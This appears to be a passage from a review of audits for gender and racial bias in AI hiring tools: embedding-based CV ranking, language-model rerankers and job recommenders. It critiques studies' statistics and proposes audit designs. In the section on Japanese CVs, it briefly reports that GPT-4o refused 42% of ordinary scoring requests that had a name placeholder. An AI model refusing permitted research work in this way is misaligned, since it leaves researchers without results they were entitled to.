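Women take more places than men in both within-race tests, but men take 22 of the 40 places in the pooled test. This is because many white men rank just below the cut-off in the white-only test but above the cut-off in the pooled test.

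White men had a significant lead over white women in five tests, and Black men had one over Black women in four. These tests cover at most nine combinations of model and occupation. If the published results are right, at least five of the 14 pooled results that favoured men therefore came from combinations in which neither group of men had a significant lead.

However, the average scores conflict in a way that different cut-offs can't explain. For the occupation "miscellaneous managers", Wilson and Caliskan report a higher mean cosine similarity for men's names than for women's, but also higher means for white women than white men and for Black women than Black men. Every group has 20 names on the same CVs, so the overall mean for each gender is the average of the means for its two racial groups. The three results therefore can't all be true of one model. They may come from different models,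 since the captions list the occupations without naming the model.

The results for GritLM are also odd. It was the only model that favored women's names in any of the pooled tests, yet it also favored Black men over Black women more often than any other model did. A swapped gender label in one of the analyses would produce this pattern. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but another researcher could check for one by rerunning the analysis with the code and data that Wilson and Caliskan have published.

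Until then, the 51.9% is weak evidence of a general preference for men. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat men as the default, but the comparison between white men and white women doesn't support this. White women were ahead in seven tests and white men in five, a split that chance could easily produce. Seshadri and colleagues' English test with names also found no consistent direction of gender bias across models.

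The results don't follow occupational stereotypes either. The three pooled tests that favoured women were for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers. Women make up only 15.4% of American engineers in the relevant category and 76.5% of human resources workers, yet no model significantly favoured women for human resources jobs. An auditor who tested only stereotypically male jobs could therefore miss bias against women in other jobs.

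### Name frequency and CV length

The finding about race depends heavily on which names the auditor chooses. For their main test, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of training text, to reflect the difference in population. White names were favoured in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 27, but they are close to 69 and 7 out of 81, so they may cover three cut-offs instead of one.

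Wilson and Caliskan then replaced the white names with others that were about as rare as the Black names. This reversed the result, and the models favoured Black names in 14 of the 27 tests and white names in six. Much of the apparent racial preference may therefore have been a preference for common names. This would still harm applicants with rare names, who in the United States are more often Black, but a developer would need to fix a different problem.

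Wilson and Caliskan give no equivalent result for gender, but their list of names allows a rough check. The typical white man's and white woman's first names both appear about 10 million times in the text collection. The median Black man's name appears about 1.8 million times, compared with about 0.5 million for the median Black woman's. If common names score higher, this difference should have helped Black men, so frequency probably doesn't explain why the models favoured Black women.

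The frequency counts are approximate because many names have other uses. "May" appears 281 million times, more often than "John", presumably because the count includes the month. "Kenya" is also a country and "Jackson" a surname. The replacement list of white women's names includes "Elmer", a man's name. Automatic matching is not enough, so someone who knows the country's names should read the list before the test begins.

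CV length also affects the results. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each CV down to a name and a job title, the number of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 17 to 23 out of 27. Significant results favouring women rose from three to nine, while those favouring men stayed at 14. The name probably has more influence on the embedding of a shortened CV because it makes up much more of a five-word text than of a CV that averages 1,154 tokens.

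Few applicants send a CV that short, but many systems store short profiles or embed each section separately. Gender could have a much larger effect when a system embeds a name with a one-line headline than when the same model embeds a full CV. An auditor should therefore test the text in the form the system embeds.

### The Turin audit of a Sentence-BERT screener

*Auditing Bias in AI-Based Hiring Systems* (Shkajoti, 2026), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, tested all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, widely used English model from the Sentence-BERT family. The 384 synthetic CVs indicated gender with an explicit label instead of a name. They covered every combination of four jobs, four levels of seniority, four nationalities, two genders and three writing styles. A program inserted the gender and nationality into otherwise identical templates of about 180 to 200 words.

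The man's version scored higher in 97.4% of the 192 matched pairs, but by an average of only 0.00475. The gap was largest for junior candidates, at 0.0070, and smallest for managers, at 0.0024. Shkajoti converted the scores into places in two ways, with very different results:

| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of all 384 CVs | 20 | 18 |
| Top 20% | 39 | 38 |
| Top 30% | 61 | 54 |
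| First place in 48 small rankings | 48 | 0 |
| Top three in the small rankings | 100 | 44 |
| Top five in the small rankings | 145 | 95 |

Each ranking contained eight CVs that differed only in gender and nationality. If the man's version ranks higher than the woman's for every nationality, a man will come first, however small the difference. The 48-to-0 result therefore shows that the model was consistent, not that a woman would have no chance against real competitors.

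In the ranking of all 384 CVs, differences in job, seniority and writing style affected the order much more than gender did, so the same score gap put women at only a slight disadvantage. Only the difference in the top 30% was statistically significant. This ranking isn't realistic either, because it compares applicants for four different jobs with each other. The effect on a real shortlist is probably between the effects in the two rankings, depending on how similar the applicants are.

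The matched design is sound, but the test has no neutral control, such as replacing one hobby with another. British CVs scored 0.0228 higher than Italian ones on average, nearly five times the gender gap, and Albanian and Moroccan CVs also scored higher than Italian ones. This doesn't look like a familiar pattern of prejudice. The model may place some words closer to business English than others, and a neutral control would help test that.

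All 192 pairs also use the same change of gender label, so the thesis's p-value of about $10^{-58}$ applies only to that label in these templates. The audit is good evidence that labelling a candidate as female slightly lowered the score this model gave. It is very little evidence about the effect of women's names, which are a far more common signal of gender on CVs.

### A scoring model trained on biased decisions

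Some recruitment systems feed the embeddings into a second model, which the developer trains on past scores or hiring decisions, instead of ranking by cosine similarity. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys simulated this with nine embedding models and synthetic English CVs. They trained the scoring model on scores deliberately biased against women, then checked whether it could find the 100 best candidates in a test set of 4,800. The data also include unbiased scores, which identify the 100 best candidates. The recall figures imply that these were 49 men and 51 women.

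With the original biographies, the system's top 100 included 44 to 48 of the 49 men, depending on the embedding model, but only 18 to 24 of the 51 women. When names, pronouns and titles were removed, the top 100 included 38 to 42 of the men and 31 to 36 of the women. The embeddings of the original biographies contained enough information about gender for the scoring model to reproduce the bias in its training scores.

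In a rough check using these results, gender leakage was a poor predictor of which embedding model would treat women worst. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had the highest leakage with the original biographies, at 99.5%, but the second-smallest gap between the shares of men and women found. GloVe, an older word-embedding model, had lower leakage, at 97.6%, but the largest gap. Across all nine models, the correlation between leakage and the gap was about −0.35 with the original biographies and −0.38 with the edited ones.

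Nine models are too few to show that leakage is unrelated to bias, especially since their leakage scores were so similar. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tuned each scoring model to balance accuracy and fairness, which may have hidden some differences. But an employer choosing between two embedding models shouldn't assume the one with slightly lower leakage will produce the fairer shortlist.

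### Does the fine-tuning method matter?

Yadav, who works at the staffing company Randstad, compared two ways of adapting multilingual E5 models. Binary fine-tuning trains a model to separate relevant pairs of texts from irrelevant ones. Knowledge distillation trains it to reproduce the outputs of another model, in this case the original E5 model of the same size. Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias, while binary fine-tuning has no detectable effect on bias in the base-sized model.

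The Bias-in-Bios and StereoSet tests measure associations in the embeddings, not positions in a ranking. For Bias-in-Bios, a collection of English web biographies, Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies in the same profession and treated lower similarity as more bias. On StereoSet, a collection of English sentences, a model's score is positive if it places a stereotypical sentence closer to the context than an anti-stereotypical one.

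| Model | Similarity of men's and women's biographies | StereoSet, professions | StereoSet, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | 0.776 | +0.0018 | −0.0017 |
| E5-base, binary fine-tuning | 0.764 | −0.0002 | +0.0142 |
| E5-base, distillation | 0.599 | +0.0129 | +0.0132 |

The large fall to 0.599 doesn't necessarily mean that men's and women's biographies moved apart. Let $\bar m$ be the average embedding of the men's biographies and $\bar f$ that of the women's. Yadav's measure is $\bar m\cdot\bar f$, but the distance between the two averages also depends on how similar the biographies are within each gender:

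$$\lVert\bar m-\bar f\rVert^2=\bar m\cdot\bar m+\bar f\cdot\bar f-2\,\bar m\cdot\bar f$$

If fine-tuning spreads all the biographies further apart, all three products fall, and the distance between the men's average and the women's average may stay the same. For example, if the average similarity among men's biographies and among women's biographies also fell to 0.599, the distance between the two averages would be zero. This probably explains why Yadav's result became unstable after an adjustment for the average embedding.

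Yadav therefore relies on StereoSet to support the conclusion, but the StereoSet results for gender don't distinguish the two methods. The binary model's score was slightly higher than the distilled model's. Only the distilled model's score was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ. The clearest evidence against distillation comes from the profession category, where the p-value of 0.0004 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 24 tests. That category covers stereotypes about people in particular jobs, which need not involve gender.

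The evidence is too weak for a developer to reject distillation on grounds of gender bias. It does support retesting a model after fine-tuning, because either method can change the embeddings. Yadav had no untouched version of the larger E5 model for comparison, so its results mix the effects of size and training. Yadav also had to leave two models adapted to occupational data out of the statistical tests, though they would have been the closest to real job-matching models.

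### Audits outside English

Jouanneau and colleagues' test of freelancer profiles is the most informative non-English audit of CV ranking. It found that most models ranked masculine wording higher in French, Spanish and German when given long project briefs. With short search queries, masculine wording still had the advantage in 24 of 33 combinations of model and language. The exceptions included the large English-focused Arctic Embed model, which favoured feminine wording in all three languages.

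Together with the English audits, this suggests that bias against women is more consistent when grammar indicates gender than when a name does. The comparison is indirect, because the tests used different models and texts.

An employer can't rely on general rankings of embedding models to choose a good one for recruitment. On MTEB, a standard set of tests for embedding models, PPLX Embed scored 65.4 and the large Arctic Embed v2 scored 58.4, but Arctic Embed v2 was better at matching profiles to Jouanneau and colleagues' project briefs.

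No published audit seems to have repeated Wilson and Caliskan's test with local names in another language and reported which gender ranked higher. TalentCLEF changed names in Spanish CVs, but its published similarity scores don't show which candidates dropped in the ranking. It is therefore unclear whether a Spanish or German woman's name helps or harms her CV when the rest of the wording is neutral.

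### Systems that employers actually use

Public evidence about deployed CV search is scarce. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan knew of no external audit of gender or racial bias in AI-based CV screening, mainly because vendors keep their systems closed. An earlier external audit of commercial hiring tools found that their results were often unstable but didn't examine gender. The large study of pymetrics didn't cover CVs.

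Regulators can get access that researchers can't. In their 2025 summary, Wilson and Caliskan describe an audit of AI recruitment software in the United Kingdom that found problems with fairness and privacy and led the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, to issue nearly 300 recommendations. These findings are a good reason to examine deployed systems, but the number of recommendations doesn't measure how many places a woman's CV drops in a ranking.

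Industry researchers have also published tests of public models rather than their employers' own systems. Yadav used no Randstad data or production models. Jouanneau and colleagues, who work at Malt, warn that their benchmark is not an audit of a hiring system under the EU AI Act.

Results from public models may not apply to a finished product, because a vendor may remove names, translate the text, fine-tune the model or add a reranker. If a product uses E5 on unedited French CVs, the public results are a strong reason to expect gender bias. Wilson and Caliskan's results are much less relevant to a product that removes names before embedding English CVs.

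An employer that already uses a product can audit it for gender bias without waiting for the vendor to open the system to researchers. The employer can create a test vacancy, load a fixed pool of synthetic CVs, and change the gender indicated on one CV at a time. The results screen shows each candidate's rank, which is enough to measure rank shifts and lost shortlist places without seeing the model or its scores. The employer should ask the vendor for a separate test environment, so that the fictional candidates don't appear in real searches or become training data.

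## What audits find when a language model scores the candidates

Some systems, including four entries to TalentCLEF 2026, use a generative language model as the reranker that orders the final shortlist. This stage needs its own test because it can be biased in the opposite direction from the embeddings. E5 embeddings tend to rank masculine wording higher, while most of the language models in recent audits slightly favour women's names on average. The direction of the bias may also depend on the occupation.

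### One CV at a time or several together

In pointwise scoring, the language model reads the vacancy and one CV and returns either a score or a yes/no answer. A program then sorts the candidates. In listwise scoring, the model reads several CVs in one prompt and ranks them. Pairwise scoring is the same with two CVs.

An audit's result can depend on whether the model compares CVs or rates them one at a time. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from that profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Nearly all the models chose the woman more often, and most tended to pick whichever candidate came first. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* notes that the preference for women was not apparent when the models rated each CV separately. When a model must choose between two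 similar CVs, a tiny preference can decide the outcome, so an auditor should use the same format as the product.

To separate gender from position, the auditor runs each pair in both orders. Let $w_1$ be the share of choices that go to the woman when her CV comes first, and $w_2$ the share when it comes second. Then

$$\text{gender preference}=\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}-\frac12,\qquad \text{position preference}=\frac{w_1-w_2}{2}$$

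Suppose the model chooses the woman 70% of the time when she is first and 44% when she is second. Averaged over both orders, it favours women by 7 percentage points relative to an even split, and the first position by 13. An auditor who always put the man first would see only the 44% and conclude that the model favours men.

With a longer list, the auditor can change only the gender on one CV and repeat the test with that CV in different positions. It is also worth testing the order that the product uses. If the language model receives the CVs in the order the embedding model ranked them, higher-ranked candidates also get any advantage of coming first.

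Pointwise scoring avoids this problem but produces many ties. If 30 of 100 CVs score 8 out of 10 and the recruiter reads only ten, the tie-breaking rule determines which ones. If that rule is the embedding order, it reintroduces the first stage's bias.

### Thirteen models answering yes or no

Of the thirteen models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, two showed no clear gap, and only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, significantly favoured men. Each model evaluated the same 48,048 pairs, one CV at a time, for about 6,000 entry-level American job ads. The table shows seven of the models.

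| Model | Release | Approved only the man | Approved only the woman | Answer changed | Women's lead in approval rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 1,750 | 827 | 5.4% | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,137 | 3,926 | 10.5% | +5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 597 | 1,484 | 4.3% | +1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 1,873 | 1,886 | 7.8% | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1,991 | 3,008 | 10.4% | +2.12 |
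| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 1,738 | 1,684 | 7.1% | −0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1,208 | 1,531 | 5.7% | +0.67 |

The other six models favoured women by 0.18 to 0.84 points. The smallest gap, for Gemma 4, would not remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Claude 3 Haiku approved 25% of candidates, so its gender gap implies approval rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women. The selection-rate ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold, with men disadvantaged. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, and its ratio is 0.98.

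Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no gender gap, but changing the name still changed its answer in 7.8% of pairs. Most of those changes probably reflect a general sensitivity to names. In the audit's race test, which compared Black and white names of the same gender, Gemini's answer changed in 8.1% of pairs. This comparison gives no sign that gender has an especially large effect on individual answers, though it isn't a clean control, because the names also differed in race.

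Gao and colleagues suggest that newer models favour women because of alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) also links alignment to the weight that models give to gender, using 29 models and 177 occupations. The explanation is plausible, but Gao and colleagues' evidence for a change over time depends on a single model from 2023.

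### Five models scoring Japanese CVs

The preference for women also appears outside English. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* had five models score Japanese CVs from 1 to 10. The same CV scored 0.162 points higher on average with a woman's name than with a man's, with a 95% interval of 0.121 to 0.203. The gap would be about the same if the woman's version scored one point higher in 16 of every 100 pairs and tied in the rest.

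The effect was largest for GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant effect. The main estimate uses 2,976 pairs, but the design should give 7,200 (60 CVs, two jobs per CV, 12 pairs of names and five models). A separate analysis produced a similar gap of 0.139, so the missing pairs probably don't change the conclusion.

The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The average gap fell only to 0.137, and the change was not statistically significant. Llama's gap became significant with the instruction, but the difference between its results with and without the instruction is small enough to be due to chance.

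Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole gap. This result was almost guaranteed, although the study treats it as evidence that models infer gender from names. The name was the only difference between the two versions, so without it the models received identical texts. The result doesn't show that removing names would work on real CVs, which contain other gender signals. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with the placeholder, so the researchers had to exclude it from this analysis.

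The identical texts are more useful as a test of repeatability. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, but 17% of these pairs still received two different scores. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.572 points, over three times the average gender gap. Auditors can still detect a small average gap across thousands of pairs, but not by comparing one woman's score with one man's. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two commercial recruitment platforms, also found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Auditors should therefore score each version several times and average the results.

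### Opposite gaps in different occupations

Language models can favour men in some jobs and women in others, leaving an average gap near zero. The best evidence is *Automating Inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, or 60 per model and occupation, with the candidate's gender assigned at random, and then scored the candidates. The registered plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), also included a version in which the model was not told the gender, which can help show whether one gender gains or the other loses.

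Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, an article on a Russian security news site, gives the results by occupation:

| Women's share of the occupation | Gap in scores |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Women about 2.7% lower |
| Over 80% | Women higher by about the same amount |
| All 98 occupations together | Close to zero |

In a simulated hiring process, women in occupations that are less than 10% female were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. With that gap, the selection-rate ratio is 0.90 if half the men pass, but 0.52 if only a tenth do.

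The gap arose partly because the models scored the same CV differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, and partly because the models had written different CVs for women and men. A classifier could still identify the intended gender in 81% of cases after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references. Tests that only swap names miss these differences in wording, which matter more as applicants use language models to write their CVs.

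Asking the models to be gender-neutral made almost no difference here either. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School points out that asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. An auditor can use such an instruction, like a deliberately added score penalty, to check that the test can detect bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) warns that audits rarely include this check.

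Carrasco Farré also argues that gaps in opposite directions explain why earlier studies disagreed. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) support this with a test on more than 14,000 synthetic CVs for the Mexican labour market, in which they changed only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher when presented as men's for jobs such as truck driver, and men's CVs scored higher when presented as women's for nursing and primary school teaching.

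The Japanese results fit this pattern less well. The models favoured women for all four jobs tested, and by similar amounts for finance manager, doctor and nurse. But the study included no heavily male job like truck driving, and the PNAS study found its clearest gaps in the jobs most dominated by one gender. Gaps in opposite directions could also cancel out in Gao and colleagues' averages. An auditor should therefore include some occupations that are overwhelmingly male and some that are overwhelmingly female.

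The wording of the job ad may also matter. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small open models on 40 invented ads. Half the ads used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The models rated how well each job suited a candidate from 1 to 10, with only the stated gender changing.

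| Candidate | Agentic ads | Communal ads |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |
| Woman's lead | −0.13 | +0.42 |

The last row compares a woman with an otherwise identical man, and shows only a small disadvantage for her under agentic wording and a larger advantage under communal wording. Kitahara and Yamaguchi nevertheless describe the results as a penalty for women under agentic wording, because women's scores differed significantly between the two types of ad and men's did not.

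The jobs also differed. The agentic ads were for posts such as regional director, and the communal ones were for posts such as patient care coordinator. The pattern remained when the researchers hid the job titles, but the descriptions still came from different jobs, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from that of occupation. An auditor could separate the two by writing two ads for the same job, one in each style.

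### When two biased stages cancel out

If the embedding stage favours men and the scoring stage favours women, the final selection rates can be equal even though the system has screened out many qualified women. In this invented example, 200 men and 200 women apply, and 40 of each are qualified. The embedding model passes on 100 people, and the language model selects 60 of them for interview, taking qualified people first within each gender.

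| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding stage passes on | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Qualified people among them | 36 of 40 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 0.56 |
| Language model selects | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 1.50 |
| **Final selection rate** | **30 of 200 (15%)** | **30 of 200 (15%)** | **1.00** |
| Qualified people interviewed | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 0.67 |

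The final ratio is the product of the ratios at the two stages, $0.67\times1.50=1$. An audit of final selection rates alone would find nothing wrong, even though 20 qualified women never reached the language model. The model filled ten of the women's interview places with unqualified women and passed over six qualified men.

No published audit seems to have measured gender bias at both stages of the same system, so it is unclear how often this happens. An auditor can check a particular system by recording which CVs pass each stage and calculating the ratios for each stage separately. The auditor should also have the language model score some CVs that the embedding stage rejected, to find out whether that stage is removing good candidates.

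The balance can also disappear when a vendor updates the language model. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in Gao and colleagues' test, but GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. If a new model in the example selected 60% of the remaining candidates of each gender, 36 men and 24 women would get interviews. The final ratio would fall from 1 to 0.67, although the new model treats both groups equally and the embeddings have not changed.

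## Auditing systems that recommend jobs to people

A job recommender can disadvantage a woman before any employer sees her CV, by never showing her a well-paid vacancy. García-Sardiña and colleagues call this an allocational harm, because the system gives different opportunities to people with the same occupation. The system doesn't shortlist candidates, so the auditor compares the pay, seniority, distance from home, hours and field of the jobs it recommends to women and men.

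Job boards also adjust their recommendations based on what people click on and apply for, so a small difference in the first recommendations can grow in later ones. An auditor can study this from outside, by creating pairs of fictitious job seekers on a live platform, or from inside, by analysing the operator's records.

### Paired profiles on a live platform

The most thorough outside audit covers China's four largest job boards. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created 2,240 profiles. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, experience, current job and desired job, and differed only in declared gender and a matching name. The profiles covered 35 types of job on each board. For each pair, the procedure was:

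1. Publish both profiles at the same time and record the first 100 jobs that the board recommends to each.
2. Return two weeks later, record the top ten jobs and apply to all of them.
3. Refresh the page and record the new top ten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more, at two-week intervals.

On average, the woman's and the man's lists had 87.6 of every 100 jobs in common, which corresponds to an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.78.

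| Women's jobs compared with men's | Jobs shown to only one of them | All jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Posted pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Share from firms with at least 1,000 staff | 2.7 points lower | 0.3 points lower |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

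Jobs shown to both women and men add nothing to the gap, so the last column is the middle one multiplied by 0.124. The average pay gap is tiny, but the difference in wording is clear. Jobs shown only to women more often mentioned patience, maternity leave, flexible schedules and physical appearance, while those shown only to men more often mentioned leadership, overtime and night work.

The gaps in experience, firm size and wording were already about as large in the first lists, before the profiles had taken any action. At that point, the profiles in a pair differed only in the gender field and the name, so the boards must have been using at least one of them. Zhang and Kuhn think it was the gender field, which boards in China may legally use. Their test can't separate the two, however, and deleting the field wouldn't fix the problem if a board's model picked up gender from the name. The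 boards don't disclose their algorithms, so it is unknown whether they used embeddings.

Some of the 12.4 differing jobs may be unrelated to gender. Boards also vary their lists to spread applicants across vacancies, and the audit had no same-gender pairs as a control to measure this variation. The gaps in the table are better evidence because they have a consistent direction.

The audit may also miss the most serious kind of steering. Both profiles in a pair worked in the same occupation and asked for more work in it, so the test was unlikely to detect a board that steers women from engineering jobs to administrative ones. An auditor can look for this by leaving the desired occupation as broad as the platform allows. On a Spanish or German board, the auditor should also test the masculine and feminine forms of the job title.

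*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) describes a much smaller test of a chatbot, which wrote job suggestions instead of ranking vacancies by their embeddings. ChatGPT-5 received three times each the profiles of 12 fictitious women and 12 fictitious men, all Italian graduates under 35. The suggested job titles and industries did not differ significantly by gender (p = 0.27 and 0.38), but the adjectives describing the candidates did (p = 0.002). With only 12 people of each gender, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in the suggested jobs.

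### Feedback from clicks and applications

Clicks can make a job board's own choices look like a user's preferences. Suppose a board shows a woman 80 assistant jobs and 20 management jobs, and she clicks on a tenth of each. She has no preference between them, but the log contains eight clicks on assistant jobs and two on management jobs. A system that ranks by click counts will show her even more assistant jobs. Dividing clicks by views gives 10% for both, but an auditor can only calculate this with a record that includes the jobs people saw and ignored. The record should also include each job's place on the list, since people click more on whatever is at the top.

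Zhang and Kuhn's repeated visits provide some evidence of feedback from applications and recruiters' behaviour, though not from clicks. In the top-ten lists, the share of jobs shown to only one gender rose from 9.7% at the start to 17.6% at the end. The gap in stereotypically female wording grew from about 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations. The gaps in pay, experience, education, firm size and stereotypically male wording showed no significant trend.

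Recommendations for two identical profiles could diverge without any gender bias, because once the lists differ slightly, the profiles are used to apply for different jobs. That could explain much of the rise to 17.6%. It is a less convincing explanation for the growing gap in wording, which consistently followed gender stereotypes.

The cause of that growth is less clear. Recruiters could find and open the profiles between visits, and pairs with more views later received lists that differed more. When Zhang and Kuhn compared lists from just before and just after the applications, none of the gaps in job characteristics had grown significantly, although the test had little statistical power. The fictitious applicants also applied to whichever jobs ranked highest, whereas a real woman who ignores stereotypical suggestions may see fewer of them over time.

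### What an operator's records can show

An operator's records cover real people and their careers, and can link each recommendation to an application or a hire. But the women and men in the records differ in many ways besides gender, so an auditor can't attribute a gap in the jobs they see to gender alone. The records also tend to lack information that the auditor needs.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency that was limited by incomplete records. The agency's system shortlists candidates instead of recommending jobs, but audits of job recommenders can face the same problem. The audit used about 497,000 entries, each linking a candidate to a vacancy. Gender was missing from 24% of them, and there was no information on candidates' skills or work experience. The agency had no record of the people its search had left out, and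 neither it nor the auditor knew whether the vendor's search used embeddings. The gender gap in shortlisting also narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a single figure for the whole period would not accurately describe any one version of the process.

Missing gender data is common in job advertising too. Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024), in *FairJob*, published a dataset of real job-ad recommendations from an advertising company that didn't know its users' gender, so the dataset contains an estimate instead. Random errors in such an estimate make a gap look smaller. If a share $e$ of both women and men have the wrong label, and the groups are equally large, then

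$$\text{measured gap}=(1-2e)\times\text{true gap}$$

If 10% of the gender labels are wrong, the audit finds only 80% of the gap. But if the operator guesses gender from the jobs people click on, it will label some men who click on nursing jobs as women, and the gap will look larger than it is.

*Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) drew on better records to audit a system developed with the French public employment service, which was not using it to make recommendations at the time. The system creates embeddings of job seekers and vacancies, picks the nearest 1,000 vacancies for each person, and reorders them with a second neural network. Its developers trained it on past hires and did not give it people's gender.

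The audit examined the top job recommended to each of 358,682 people registered in one region during a week in 2022. The jobs recommended to women paid 2.3% less than those recommended to men, had 2.9 fewer hours a week and were half a kilometre closer to home. They were also 41 percentage points less likely to be in an occupation where women make up under 20% of job seekers.

### Word embeddings in Dutch and English

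Dutch data show a larger pay gap. In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) removed names and contact details, then represented each CV and vacancy by the average of its word embeddings. They matched each of 10,000 CVs to the nearest of 23,501 vacancies with salary information. The women's matches paid €25.28 an hour on average and the men's €26.09, a difference of about €1,680 a year for full-time work. The medians differed by only €0.22 an hour, so highly paid matches seem to account for much of the average gap.

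One possible cause is wording. Gido Schoenmacker, who worked on the study, told DutchNews.nl (2022) that phrases such as "success oriented" are more common both on men's CVs and in ads for better-paid jobs. But the men and women in the sample could also differ in occupation and experience, so the €1,680 doesn't measure the effect of gender alone. The experiment was also offline and used a very simple recommender, and the researchers had no data to check whether the recommended jobs suited people.

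*Gender Bias in Computer Science Job Advertisements* (Dutta, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft, looked at wording more directly. Dutta collected 469,967 English-language computing ads from LinkedIn and labelled most of them masculine or feminine using lists of gendered words. A language model then wrote 16,000 CVs, with instructions to use "self-promoting and confident words" for men and "communal and involved words" for women. Four of the five recommenders used word embeddings. The fifth instead used TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight.

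With all five methods, feminine-worded ads made up a slightly larger share of women's recommendations than of men's, by 3.4 to 4.3 percentage points. With TF-IDF, the shares were 86.3% for women and 82.7% for men. With the embedding methods, they were 43% to 48% for women and 39% to 45% for men.

Dutta nevertheless describes TF-IDF as much less balanced, because it showed feminine-worded ads far more often than masculine-worded ones. That metric compares how often the two kinds of ads are shown, not how the system treats women and men. A system that showed everyone the same feminine-worded ads would score badly even though it treated women and men identically.

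The small difference between genders is also hard to interpret, because the instructions for writing the CVs created it. Dutta acknowledges that the CVs may contain some of the gendered words used to label the ads. However, the thesis's example of a woman's CV includes "spearheaded" and "driving innovation", so the model may not have followed the instructions closely. The test shows that recommenders respond to wording, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be for real applicants.

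### If men and women search for different jobs

Some of the gaps in real data exist because women and men ask for different jobs. A recommender that gives a part-time vacancy to someone who asked for part-time work is doing what she wants, and ignoring her request to equalise the averages would make it worse for her. An auditor can therefore compare women and men with similar preferences. Bied and colleagues use the model

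$$Y=\mu(Z)+\tau G+\varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is a characteristic of the recommended job, such as its pay, and $Z$ is what the person is looking for, including occupation, wage, location and hours, together with qualifications. $G$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, $\varepsilon$ is random variation, and $\tau$ is the gap that remains after controlling for $Z$.

The comparison only works if women and men make similar searches, so Bied and colleagues left out the roughly one third of job seekers whose gender was very easy to predict from their searches and backgrounds. The table compares women's top recommendation with men's.

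| Characteristic | Everyone | Comparable job seekers, no controls | Comparable job seekers, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Permanent contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Occupation with under 20% women | −41 points | −22 points | −3 points |
| Distance from home | −0.47 km | −0.23 km | +0.40 km |
| Fit with the person's own criteria, from 0 to 1 | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

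Most of the gaps shrink greatly. Among the comparable job seekers, about 25% of the pay gap remains unexplained (0.4% out of 1.6%). Bied and colleagues report 17% because they divide the 0.4% by the gap among all job seekers.

Controlling for field of work makes much less difference in the Dutch data. In 15 of the 21 fields that job seekers could choose, the women's matches paid less than the men's. Weighting these gaps by the number of CVs in each field gives an average of about €0.81 an hour, the same as the overall gap. But the fields are very broad ("Medical/Healthcare" can include both surgeons and care assistants), so a finer control might still explain much of the gap.

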